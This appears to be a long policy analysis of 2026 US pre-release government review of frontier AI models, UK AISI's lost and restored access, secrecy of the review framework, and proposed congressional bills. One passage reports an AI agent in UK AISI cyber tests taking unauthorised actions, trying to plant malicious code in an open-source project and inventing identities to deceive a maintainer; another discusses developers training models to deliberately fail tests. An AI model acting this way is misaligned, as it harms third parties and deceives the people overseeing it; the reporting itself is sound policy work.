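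In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), senators asked whether the administration would use export controls to restrict foreign nationals inside the country, and how it could reconcile this with the June order. The order rules out a mandatory licence under its section on frontier models, but Section 5 leaves agencies' other legal authority unchanged.

Axios reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the framework. The United Kingdom learned in September that much depended on qualifying.

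### How UK AISI lost access and got it back

UK AISI had been one of Anthropic's closest outside testers. In September 2025 the company said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The testers tried to get around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. The company later limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after the US government's review, but still let UK AISI test it.

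Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. UK AISI had no access to it before release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that similar organisations in the United States did get the model, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026).

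The institute still had access to some models. The Cabinet Office said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in access but pointed to that test. He argued that the institute could still test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint.

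De Zoete's argument works well for tracking what AI can do, because a test of Astra gives some idea of how far the best models have come. It works less well for safeguards, which differ from one developer to the next. UK AISI also had particular reason to examine Mythos 5.1. In cyber tests of its predecessor and another model, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. The predecessor, Mythos 5, was responsible for 17 of them. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some protections. Anthropic reported that severely harmful actions in its own simulations fell from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1, but UK AISI could not check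 that improvement before the launch.

On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, adding, "They're American companies," and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment.

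It is still unclear why UK AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. Politico thought Anthropic appeared to have followed ONCD's request, and the company's remark about coordinating with the government fits that explanation. But nobody has said when ONCD made the request, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations after the incidents with Mythos 5, which could have contributed but wouldn't explain why American organisations still got the new model.

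The official's claim about a policy for every new model is also hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of Astra before release only a few weeks earlier. The Americans may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested. Bloomberg called the request a change of US policy.

The request set an order for testing and did not ban British tests, but the timing could have much the same effect as a ban. If US agencies used their full 30 days and the developer then released the model to partners on schedule, Britain would have no time to review it before that release. ITPro linked the request to models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on September 22, 19 days after Astra went to its first outside organisations. At that pace, the developer would have to delay the launch, or the second reviewer would lose its chance to influence the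 model.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters. The day after the Telegraph's report, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech in London that the government had worked with the United States and the developers to "retain" access before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a summit of AI developers, hosted by King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland, with helping the talks, and that the Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

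Narayan said the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. That is a Google model, whereas the September request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't name the other models or say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. These October statements, the latest public account of the institute's access, show that British testing had resumed with at least one leading developer, but not whether it was back to normal with Anthropic.

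When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Oxford researchers had already warned Parliament about this after the June export controls, in evidence described in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. A voluntary arrangement with an American developer gives UK AISI little protection if the American government objects.

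### Researchers, civil society and the public

Independent researchers, advocacy groups and ordinary users are left out because of their role, whatever their nationality or technical skill. Officials may share assessments with researchers, but the June order gives no one a right to receive them. In their August letter, the senators asked the administration whether independent experts had any chance to take part.

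Outsiders can take part by building tests for the government. Scale AI, a private company, developed a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with CAISI under a research partnership announced in February 2025. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could serve either useful or harmful purposes, and Scale tried them on roughly 30 frontier models. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This kind of partnership lets an outsider shape what the government can measure, but not see a confidential review or find out what officials did with the results.

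Outside evaluators can also work directly for developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they are expanding this work, and the Accord's signatories promised to bring in an external auditor or evaluator. NPR describes the relationship as lopsided, because evaluators have no uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. The company grants their access, so this work does not give them a role in the government's review.

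Civil society organizations are not in any of the four groups of companies. They can write to the White House or ask members of Congress to question officials, and some have done both. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). People outside government have therefore lost one of the few ways to see how it judges models.

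The British government is also selective about what it discloses. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government did not give a running commentary on which models it was testing. In October he named Gemini 4 Argon to show that access had resumed.

### Who picks the trusted partners

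The June order does not define trusted partners or set criteria for choosing them, so the clearest evidence of how selection works comes from individual releases. The government's role in those releases has varied considerably.

Anthropic chose the first organisations to receive Mythos Preview in April. By late June, the Commerce Department was deciding who could use Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners", and that the company no longer needed a licence to provide the model to a list of specific organisations. Reddie described the recipients as major US firms and government agencies. In his statement, Lutnick explained why the government was willing to allow access, but not why it chose some companies over others. He made the decision even though the June order gives Commerce only a consulting role in designing the framework.

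White House offices reportedly asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 in a similar way, giving government-approved partners access first. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used Project Glasswing, its own programme for defenders, but kept access within the United States while it talked to the government about expanding it. None of these cases shows the order's joint selection working under the completed framework, but they suggest that a company's own choice of partners may not be enough for the models officials worry about most.

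Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order a step in the right direction. But he warned that the government's role in choosing partners, along with vague criteria for covered models, gave the executive "a great deal of discretion", according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. The order's published text supports his concern, since it gives organisations that officials turn down no way to appeal.

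### What early access is worth

For a hospital, bank or software maker, the main benefit is time to repair its systems before attackers can use an equally strong model. Narayan said that frontier AI had helped find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two British government pilots. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* also reports him saying that the government's vulnerability-monitoring service had cut the time needed to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These are the minister's figures, and the faster repairs may not be due to AI. The difference matters because an organisation with two weeks' notice can finish before wider release if it takes eight days to install a fix, but not if it takes 50.

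Partners may also get a more useful version of the model. Ticong explains that Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do sensitive cyber and biology work that Fable blocks. Partners can therefore keep an advantage after the public gets Fable. A partner company can also learn to use the model and build it into its products before its rivals have access, which is why Nolan's critics see selection as a way of deciding who gets a head start.

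The June order gives rural hospitals and community banks no way to apply for early access, and the partners Reddie described for Mythos 5 were major companies and government agencies.

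## The case for a small, confidential review

Officials and participating companies have given public reasons for a review that is quick, voluntary and limited to a few very capable models. They have said much less about why its rules should stay unpublished, so anyone stating the full case for secrecy has to reconstruct parts of it from the June order and from remarks on related subjects.

### What officials and OpenAI have argued

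The White House fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, bases the case on partnership with industry. It says the government should work with AI companies without stifling them, protect intellectual property and critical systems from adversaries, and get the best technology into use quickly. It also says the administration does not pick winners and losers. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) gave a simpler purpose, an "early look" at powerful models.

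National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross made the fullest official case on August 4 at Black Hat, a security conference. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials finished writing it. He wanted a flexible structure for industry and government to share information, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* reports that he added in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time" to secure their systems while keeping the technology from adversaries.

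These are reasons to keep the review voluntary and fast, but they don't explain why the August framework is secret. The June order gives no reason for classifying the tests and doesn't require officials to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that three unnamed sources said the White House would keep the text private, and that the White House declined to comment. Forlini found it unclear whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside experts' input, or something else. The unnamed official who said that unclassified documents need not be "broadcast" was denying a duty to publish, not giving a reason for secrecy. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

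Officials may have regarded the document as unfinished. In September a White House official told Axios that the administration was still working with industry to put the framework into practice. Being unfinished could justify a delay, or a note on the published text that it might change. It's a weaker reason for withholding a text that companies already have to use when deciding whether to submit a model.

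OpenAI has argued for expert review by the federal government. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts who have the resources and access to classified systems. He wanted the best testers to examine the most capable models, and he wanted trusted defenders to get those models quickly. But he criticised an "undefined federal process". Shortly before officials finished the framework, OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* asked for defined criteria and timelines, with a central role for CAISI. On September 9, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI therefore supports a small group of expert reviewers, but not unpublished rules.

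### Keeping the tests from adversaries and developers

No official appears to have publicly explained why the tests are classified, but there are two plausible reasons.

One argument for keeping the tests secret is that foreign adversaries could learn from them. A cyber benchmark shows which methods of attack the government's testers know how to measure, and some of its tasks may draw on what the NSA has learned through intelligence work. A foreign agency that read the tasks could work out which methods the Americans would recognise and which they would probably miss.

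Semafor's *View* comes close to this argument. It says the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start, which is worth keeping private because it could have strategic value in cyber offence and defence. But it adds that secrecy about the whole process doesn't inspire confidence, and points out that the government doesn't use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety.

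The argument for secrecy is strong for the tasks, the systems that models attack in them, and detailed scores for each method. It's weaker for the threshold, which means little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks. It doesn't justify hiding the list of participants, because knowing that Google took part wouldn't help an adversary work out what the NSA can detect. Tech Policy Press accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but argues that officials should publicly state the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director reaches a decision.

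The other reason is that developers can train a model for a test if they know what is in it. On public leaderboards they want high scores, but here a low score could keep a model out of the review. A developer could train a model to refuse or fail the test's tasks while leaving most of the underlying ability in place. Developers can also train on the test by accident, if published tasks end up in their training data. Testers therefore need tasks that developers haven't seen. Exam boards, for the same reason, publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret until the day of the exam. This argument would likewise justify hiding the tasks and their answers, but not the subjects they cover or the general method of scoring.

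Preventing companies from gaming the test would also mean hiding the tasks from the companies under review, which fits poorly with the official documents. The White House describes the classified benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models", and the June order lets officials share assessments with developers. If companies receive only a score, they learn little that would help them train for the test. If they can run the tasks themselves, the companies with the strongest motive to game the test have access to it, while the public and uninvited companies don't. Officials haven't said publicly which arrangement they intend.

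### Protecting unreleased models

The argument for confidentiality has the firmest basis in official text, because the June order calls for nondisclosure and the protection of intellectual property. Testers learn most when developers give them things that no customer sees, such as a model with reduced safeguards or details of how it was trained. A leak could help a rival copy the model or an attacker misuse it. Since the review is voluntary, a developer that fears a leak can decline to submit its model, so the government has to promise confidentiality to get useful access.

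Developers have reason to worry about copying. CyberScoop reported that US security agencies in September accused Chinese AI companies of trying to illegally "distill" American frontier models, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. The Congressional Research Service has also warned that federal stores of model details could become a target for theft, which is a good reason to limit how many copies exist and how many people can access them.

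The case for confidentiality covers the model's weights, its less protected versions, details of its design, and any jailbreak the developer hasn't fixed. For a short time it also covers the fact that a review is happening, because rivals could infer that a launch is probably weeks away. Much of this justification is temporary. Once the model is on sale, its existence is no longer secret, and a general description of a fixed flaw is much less useful to an attacker than a working method would have been before the fix.

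Officials wrote the framework as a set of general rules for handling models, so it shouldn't need to contain any developer's trade secrets. Publishing those rules might even increase participation, because a company that officials haven't briefed could then judge whether its model would be safe with the government.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes redactions in developers' public safety reports to protect security and trade secrets. But it also proposes that developers publicly disclose what government evaluators found and how the developers responded.

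### Would publication drive companies away?

Supporters of confidentiality can reply that OpenAI made that proposal for a mandatory system, in which its competitors would face the same disclosure. If every finding of a voluntary review became public, a company that submitted a model would risk bad headlines, losing customers and giving plaintiffs evidence for lawsuits, and it could avoid these risks by staying away. Developers would submit fewer models, and the government would know less about the models it most needs to understand. This is again a reconstruction, since officials don't seem to have made the argument in public.

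The main evidence against the case for confidentiality is that OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted some publication since they signed their agreements in 2024. Both companies published accounts of the problems that government testers found in 2025. CAISI also published information about models' capabilities until officials reportedly told it to pause its reports in June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Neither company had left by then, and three more had signed agreements in May.

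The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own accounts of the testing after making improvements. Their experience shows that companies can tolerate some publication, but not that they would keep submitting models if the government automatically released every finding, including embarrassing ones they disputed.

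Companies may also have reasons to stay that don't depend on secrecy. An unnamed source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". If so, they would probably accept more disclosure than the argument assumes.

The worry about cooperation is a good reason to give developers time to fix flaws and a chance to request redactions before publication, but a poor reason to withhold even a short summary after release, especially when the company has already discussed the review, as OpenAI did with Astra.

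### Starting with a few closed models

The case for reviewing only a few models is independent of secrecy and starts from the claim that dangerous new abilities appear first in the most capable models, which are mostly closed. Few people have both the technical skill and the security clearance to test them. If the government spread those people over dozens of weaker models, it would examine the strongest ones less thoroughly, so it should review the strongest first.

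This seems to be how the administration chose its focus. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the review would concentrate on US developers' leading products. The article describes open models as less capable, but that is open to dispute. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, published in The Straits Times the same week, describes a wave of Chinese open models that rivalled top American ones, though it says earlier Chinese models had typically lagged behind.

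Because testers are scarce, OpenAI wants CAISI to gain new duties only as it gains staff, equipment and funding, and to evaluate only the most capable models. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or hardware.

Anthropic (2026) would also limit its proposed rules to large developers. A company would count as large if it trained models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and also passed one of two financial tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A start-up that trained one large model on a modest budget would be exempt. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

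Anthropic's proposal also shows that officials can keep the number of participants small without hiding how they choose them. Any company could read the figures in the proposal and work out whether the rules applied to it. A shortage of testers justifies reviewing only a few models, chosen by capability, but not choosing companies by their existing contacts with officials or passing over a very capable model because its developer wasn't at the August briefing.

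### Moving within 30 days

Cairncross says speed is essential, and the June order limits the government to 30 days. A small group is more likely to finish on time, though officials haven't publicly linked the limit to the number of participants. Each extra reviewer needs a clearance, access to a secure system and time to form an opinion, and any extra objections take time to settle. If the review overruns, the developer either releases the model without a full answer or makes hospitals and banks wait longer for a tool they could use to repair their systems.

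This is a sound reason to limit how many people handle a model and to refuse public comment during testing, but not to hide the rules, which officials can publish before the 30 days begin. Cairncross's remark about 48 hours is an objection to slow regulation, but officials could revise a voluntary framework on a public website as quickly as one they circulate privately.

One argument for secrecy is that published rules are harder to change, because companies plan around them and critics attack every revision. This has some merit, but the companies at the briefing can plan around the private rules too. Reportedly, no single office is in charge, which also weakens the argument about speed.

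OpenAI wants developers to remain free to give models to independent researchers and outside evaluators before or alongside CAISI's tests. This could bring in more expertise without lengthening the official review or enlarging the government's group.

### Leaving out open-weight models

The White House has not explained why the framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. Tech Brew suggested that reviewing them for safety would be "pretty toothless", since anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. Restrictions after release would also achieve little because nobody can recall the copies, so officials would do better to spend their time on models that a developer can still change.

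Chinese developers give officials a further reason to keep the review small. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary American review "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The unnamed source who mentioned "good graces" said China doesn't care about them.

These points are persuasive about models that are already public and about developers who would never volunteer. They don't apply to an American company willing to submit an open-weight model before publishing it. For that company, testing at that stage is the last chance to change the release. Removing the model's safeguards would defeat only the tests of those safeguards, so evaluators could still measure what the model can do and warn defenders what to expect.

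Tech Brew thought the more likely motive was to encourage American companies to build open models that could compete with China's. On the day of the August briefing, Cairncross said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Sparing developers a month's wait would help. But the review is voluntary, so officials could let developers submit open models without delaying those who chose not to.

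Officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering adding open-weight models to the policy, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to make government safety reviews mandatory for both open and closed models, The Straits Times reported.

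## The case for published rules and a reviewer set up by law

Critics of the secrecy accept part of the case for confidentiality. On September 9, 2026, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the August framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit in Washington, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, though CBS News attributed the letter to the Center for Democracy and Technology alone. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) lists both conservative-leaning groups, such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and consumer advocates, such as Public Citizen, among the signatories.

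### What the letter asks for

The letter is public as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories ask for the whole framework but concede that officials may have legitimate confidentiality or national security reasons to withhold some portions. They call it an "unequivocal duty" to tell the public which standards and requirements the framework sets, how it is structured and how it works in practice. They also want policymakers in Congress to have full access while writing their own rules for frontier AI, and they attach no exception to that request.

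The groups don't ask for the results of any review, the names of companies that have submitted models, or the list of trusted partners. They don't mention the classified benchmark either, although "standards" could be read to include the threshold it sets. If the White House granted the whole request, the public would know how officials are supposed to review a model like GPT-6 Astra, but not what the testers found.

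In the press release for the letter, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, Rocco goes further than the letter does and calls the framework the only federal check on AI models before deployment. This overstates the framework's role. CAISI had been testing unreleased models for well over a year before the framework existed, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market.

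### Does a voluntary framework need publishing?

The August framework isn't law, and a developer that ignores it commits no offence. Officials might therefore reply to the letter that they owe the public no more than they would for any other private arrangement with a company. That reply is much stronger against some of the supporters' four arguments for publication than against others.

One argument for published rules is that the public has a right to know "the government's interpretation of the law", as Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News. This argument is strongest where a government punishes people, because it is unfair to punish them under rules they had no chance to read. The August framework carries no penalties, so the argument doesn't apply to it in that stronger form.

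But the framework also contains rules for officials, including how they handle and secure a company's unreleased model. The arrangement also affects people who never agreed to it, such as the staff of a rural hospital that doesn't get early access to a tool for repairing its systems. A developer's consent can't settle what officials owe those people. Gold reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued the administration in early September to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that signed the letter, argues that the review already works like a licence without explicit authority from Congress. If it does, calling the review voluntary is a poor answer to Harper, but that depends on how free companies are to refuse.

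Companies left out of the talks complain, more practically, that they can't plan around rules they can't see. A start-up with a launch in June would like to know in January whether to allow a month for government review and what its engineers could do with the model during that time. The review is voluntary, which helps the administration's case because the start-up can launch without it. An unnamed White House official also told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" industry partners than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

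The planning argument doesn't strictly require publication, though, because officials could send the framework to every developer that asked, leaving the public no better informed. If "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" are as loosely defined as the anonymous accounts suggest, then even with full publication the start-up would learn how officials handle a model but not whether they would want to see its own.

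A third reason to publish is that outside experts can find mistakes in the tests. UK AISI publishes the limits of its tests, so readers of its reports can look for mistakes, but nobody outside the American review can do the same. This reason applies even if the review is voluntary, because a faulty test still misleads officials.

However, the June order puts the tests in the classified benchmark, which is separate from the framework. Publishing the framework would let experts criticise the review's design, such as the reported exclusion of open-weight models, but not its scoring. Letting outsiders check the tests would require more than the 28 organisations asked for.

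The remaining argument is that people can't rely on a review if they don't know its standard. After the August briefing, Americans for Responsible Innovation said the framework was a rulebook for protecting the public, not a "handshake deal". "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the group wrote, as quoted by Nolan. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote on X that the country couldn't regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules", according to Forlini.

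McGuire makes two separate complaints, that the rules are secret and that they are voluntary, but the problems are worse in combination. A secret rule at least forces companies to do something if it is compulsory, and a voluntary rule lets customers see who follows it and what that involves if it is public. When a rule is neither compulsory nor public, outsiders have very little information. A bank's security chief who hears that the government reviewed a model before launch can't tell whether the testers spent four weeks attacking it or two days running a standard set of questions.

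This seems to me the strongest of the four arguments, and pointing out that the review is voluntary makes it stronger.

Still, a secret review may be worth doing, because the government gets its head start even if the public learns nothing. But neither officials nor companies can fairly cite it as a reason to trust a model. For the review to justify that trust, people would need the result as well as the standard, and the letter calls only for the standard.

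### Why critics want a civilian reviewer created by Congress

Even if the framework were published, the NSA director would still decide which models it covers. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objects to that too. She told Nolan's readers in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus.

The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) makes a fuller case for legislation. The centre, a law and policy institute, doubts that the agencies named in the June order can do the work. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. The Treasury understands threats to banks but, in the centre's view, lacks the expertise to lead on AI. The centre also worries that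 developers could appeal to Trump over a particular model, as David Sacks reportedly did when he helped delay the order after leaving his White House role. It argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models.

Recent experience gives Trahan's argument mixed support. CAISI and the Commerce Department are both civilian, but CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and the department blocked Anthropic's models in June without a public process. Moving the review out of the NSA would therefore not make it open. A statute could make it open by imposing duties that officials can't drop with a memo, such as publishing certain documents, giving written reasons and defending a decision in court.

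The best argument for keeping the NSA involved is its knowledge of cyberattacks, which a new civilian office would struggle to match. Congress could use the agency's expertise without giving it the final decision. NSA specialists already advise an office in the Commerce Department through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California supports legislation for a different reason. In October he said that voluntary promises would fail because of "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that delays a model to make it safer can lose ground to a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to do less than it would if all had to follow the same rule. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", but Schiff argues for compulsory rules. Congress could accept his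 argument and still keep much of the testing secret.

### Three proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, though they differ a good deal in how they would do this. None would override stronger state laws.

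Of the three, only the FRONTIER Act is easy to compare in detail with the June order, because its July text is public. Trahan issued a revised summary on November 19 but had not released the full new text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The table therefore uses the July version for details of the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues' comparison for the other two.

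| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must submit models | The largest developers must give a licensed outside verifier access; no routine submission to the government | Developers of advanced models, which need approval before release | AI companies, which must accept government evaluators on the inside |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | The government |
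| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, subject to court review | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| Publication | Safety frameworks, redacted audit reports and a report on each new model | Outside the scope of Hashim and colleagues' comparison | Outside the scope of Hashim and colleagues' comparison |
| Power to stop a release | Temporary emergency orders | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

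#### The FRONTIER Act

The July bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on richer developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan sets out the tiers, which are based on figures from the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

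Under this bill, large developers would have to publish a frontier AI framework, meaning their own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. An independent auditor would check each year whether they had followed it, and a redacted version of the audit would be public. Every developer of a frontier model, whatever its size, would also publish a report on the model's capabilities, restrictions and risk assessments by the time it deployed the model. Companies could redact trade secrets and security details.

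Only very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether a developer's protections are good enough. A developer that had earned $3 billion over three years and spent $12 billion on AI would count as large but not very large, so it could train one of the world's strongest models without having to hire a verifier.

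These provisions would give the public far more information than the June order does. They would not replace the government's early access to models, because developers wouldn't routinely have to give government testers a model before release. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

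The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing a final order would require a new written finding. Each order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in federal court in Washington.

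Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June, when the federal government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still be able to force another suspension like June's by arguing that export controls rest on different grounds.

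The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also treats open-weight models differently from how the August framework reportedly does. It gives the release of a covered model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has complained that regulation goes out of date almost at once, which is a fair challenge to the bill. Officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, after publishing drafts and taking comments. But the bill leaves the choice of tests to the verifiers, who would have to explain how they would keep their methods current and could lose their licences if the methods became obsolete. The computing threshold is less flexible because officials could raise it but not lower it, so the law would not cover dangerous models that needed less computation.

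The new office has drawn criticism too. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its head, an under secretary for AI security, so the office would be civilian but not independent of the administration. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI, although an earlier draft gave a CAISI director broadly the same responsibilities. The essay also expresses doubt that another office in the same department would be an improvement.

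#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system in which private verification organisations do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The June order states explicitly that it does not set up a licence, so whether the comparison holds depends on how much pressure companies face in practice. A formal licence would at least make clear whether a developer needed permission.

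The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Trahan's idea of a civilian reviewer, even though she is promoting a different bill. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards.

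CAISI would also be able to limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on July 1, 2027, those measures would start in January 2029. Officials would need some of that time to hire evaluators, but by then the models they were hired to test would be several generations old.

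### What Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic has wanted Congress to set rules for powerful models since at least June 2026, when it published its *Advanced AI Framework*. In October, Politico reported that the company was circulating a draft bill. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the June proposals and would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to publish safety plans and reports on new models. Registered outside evaluators would examine the companies and their models.

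Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, and no other agency could suspend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. The two proposals set similar thresholds for deaths and damage, but Anthropic's draft covers only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

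Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) argued more harshly in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. That is plausible, because officials stopped Anthropic's models in June without going to a judge. Anthropic has an interest in preventing a repeat, though requiring officials to persuade a court would also protect its competitors from arbitrary decisions.

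The draft would also override some state laws. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its own bill is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong one.

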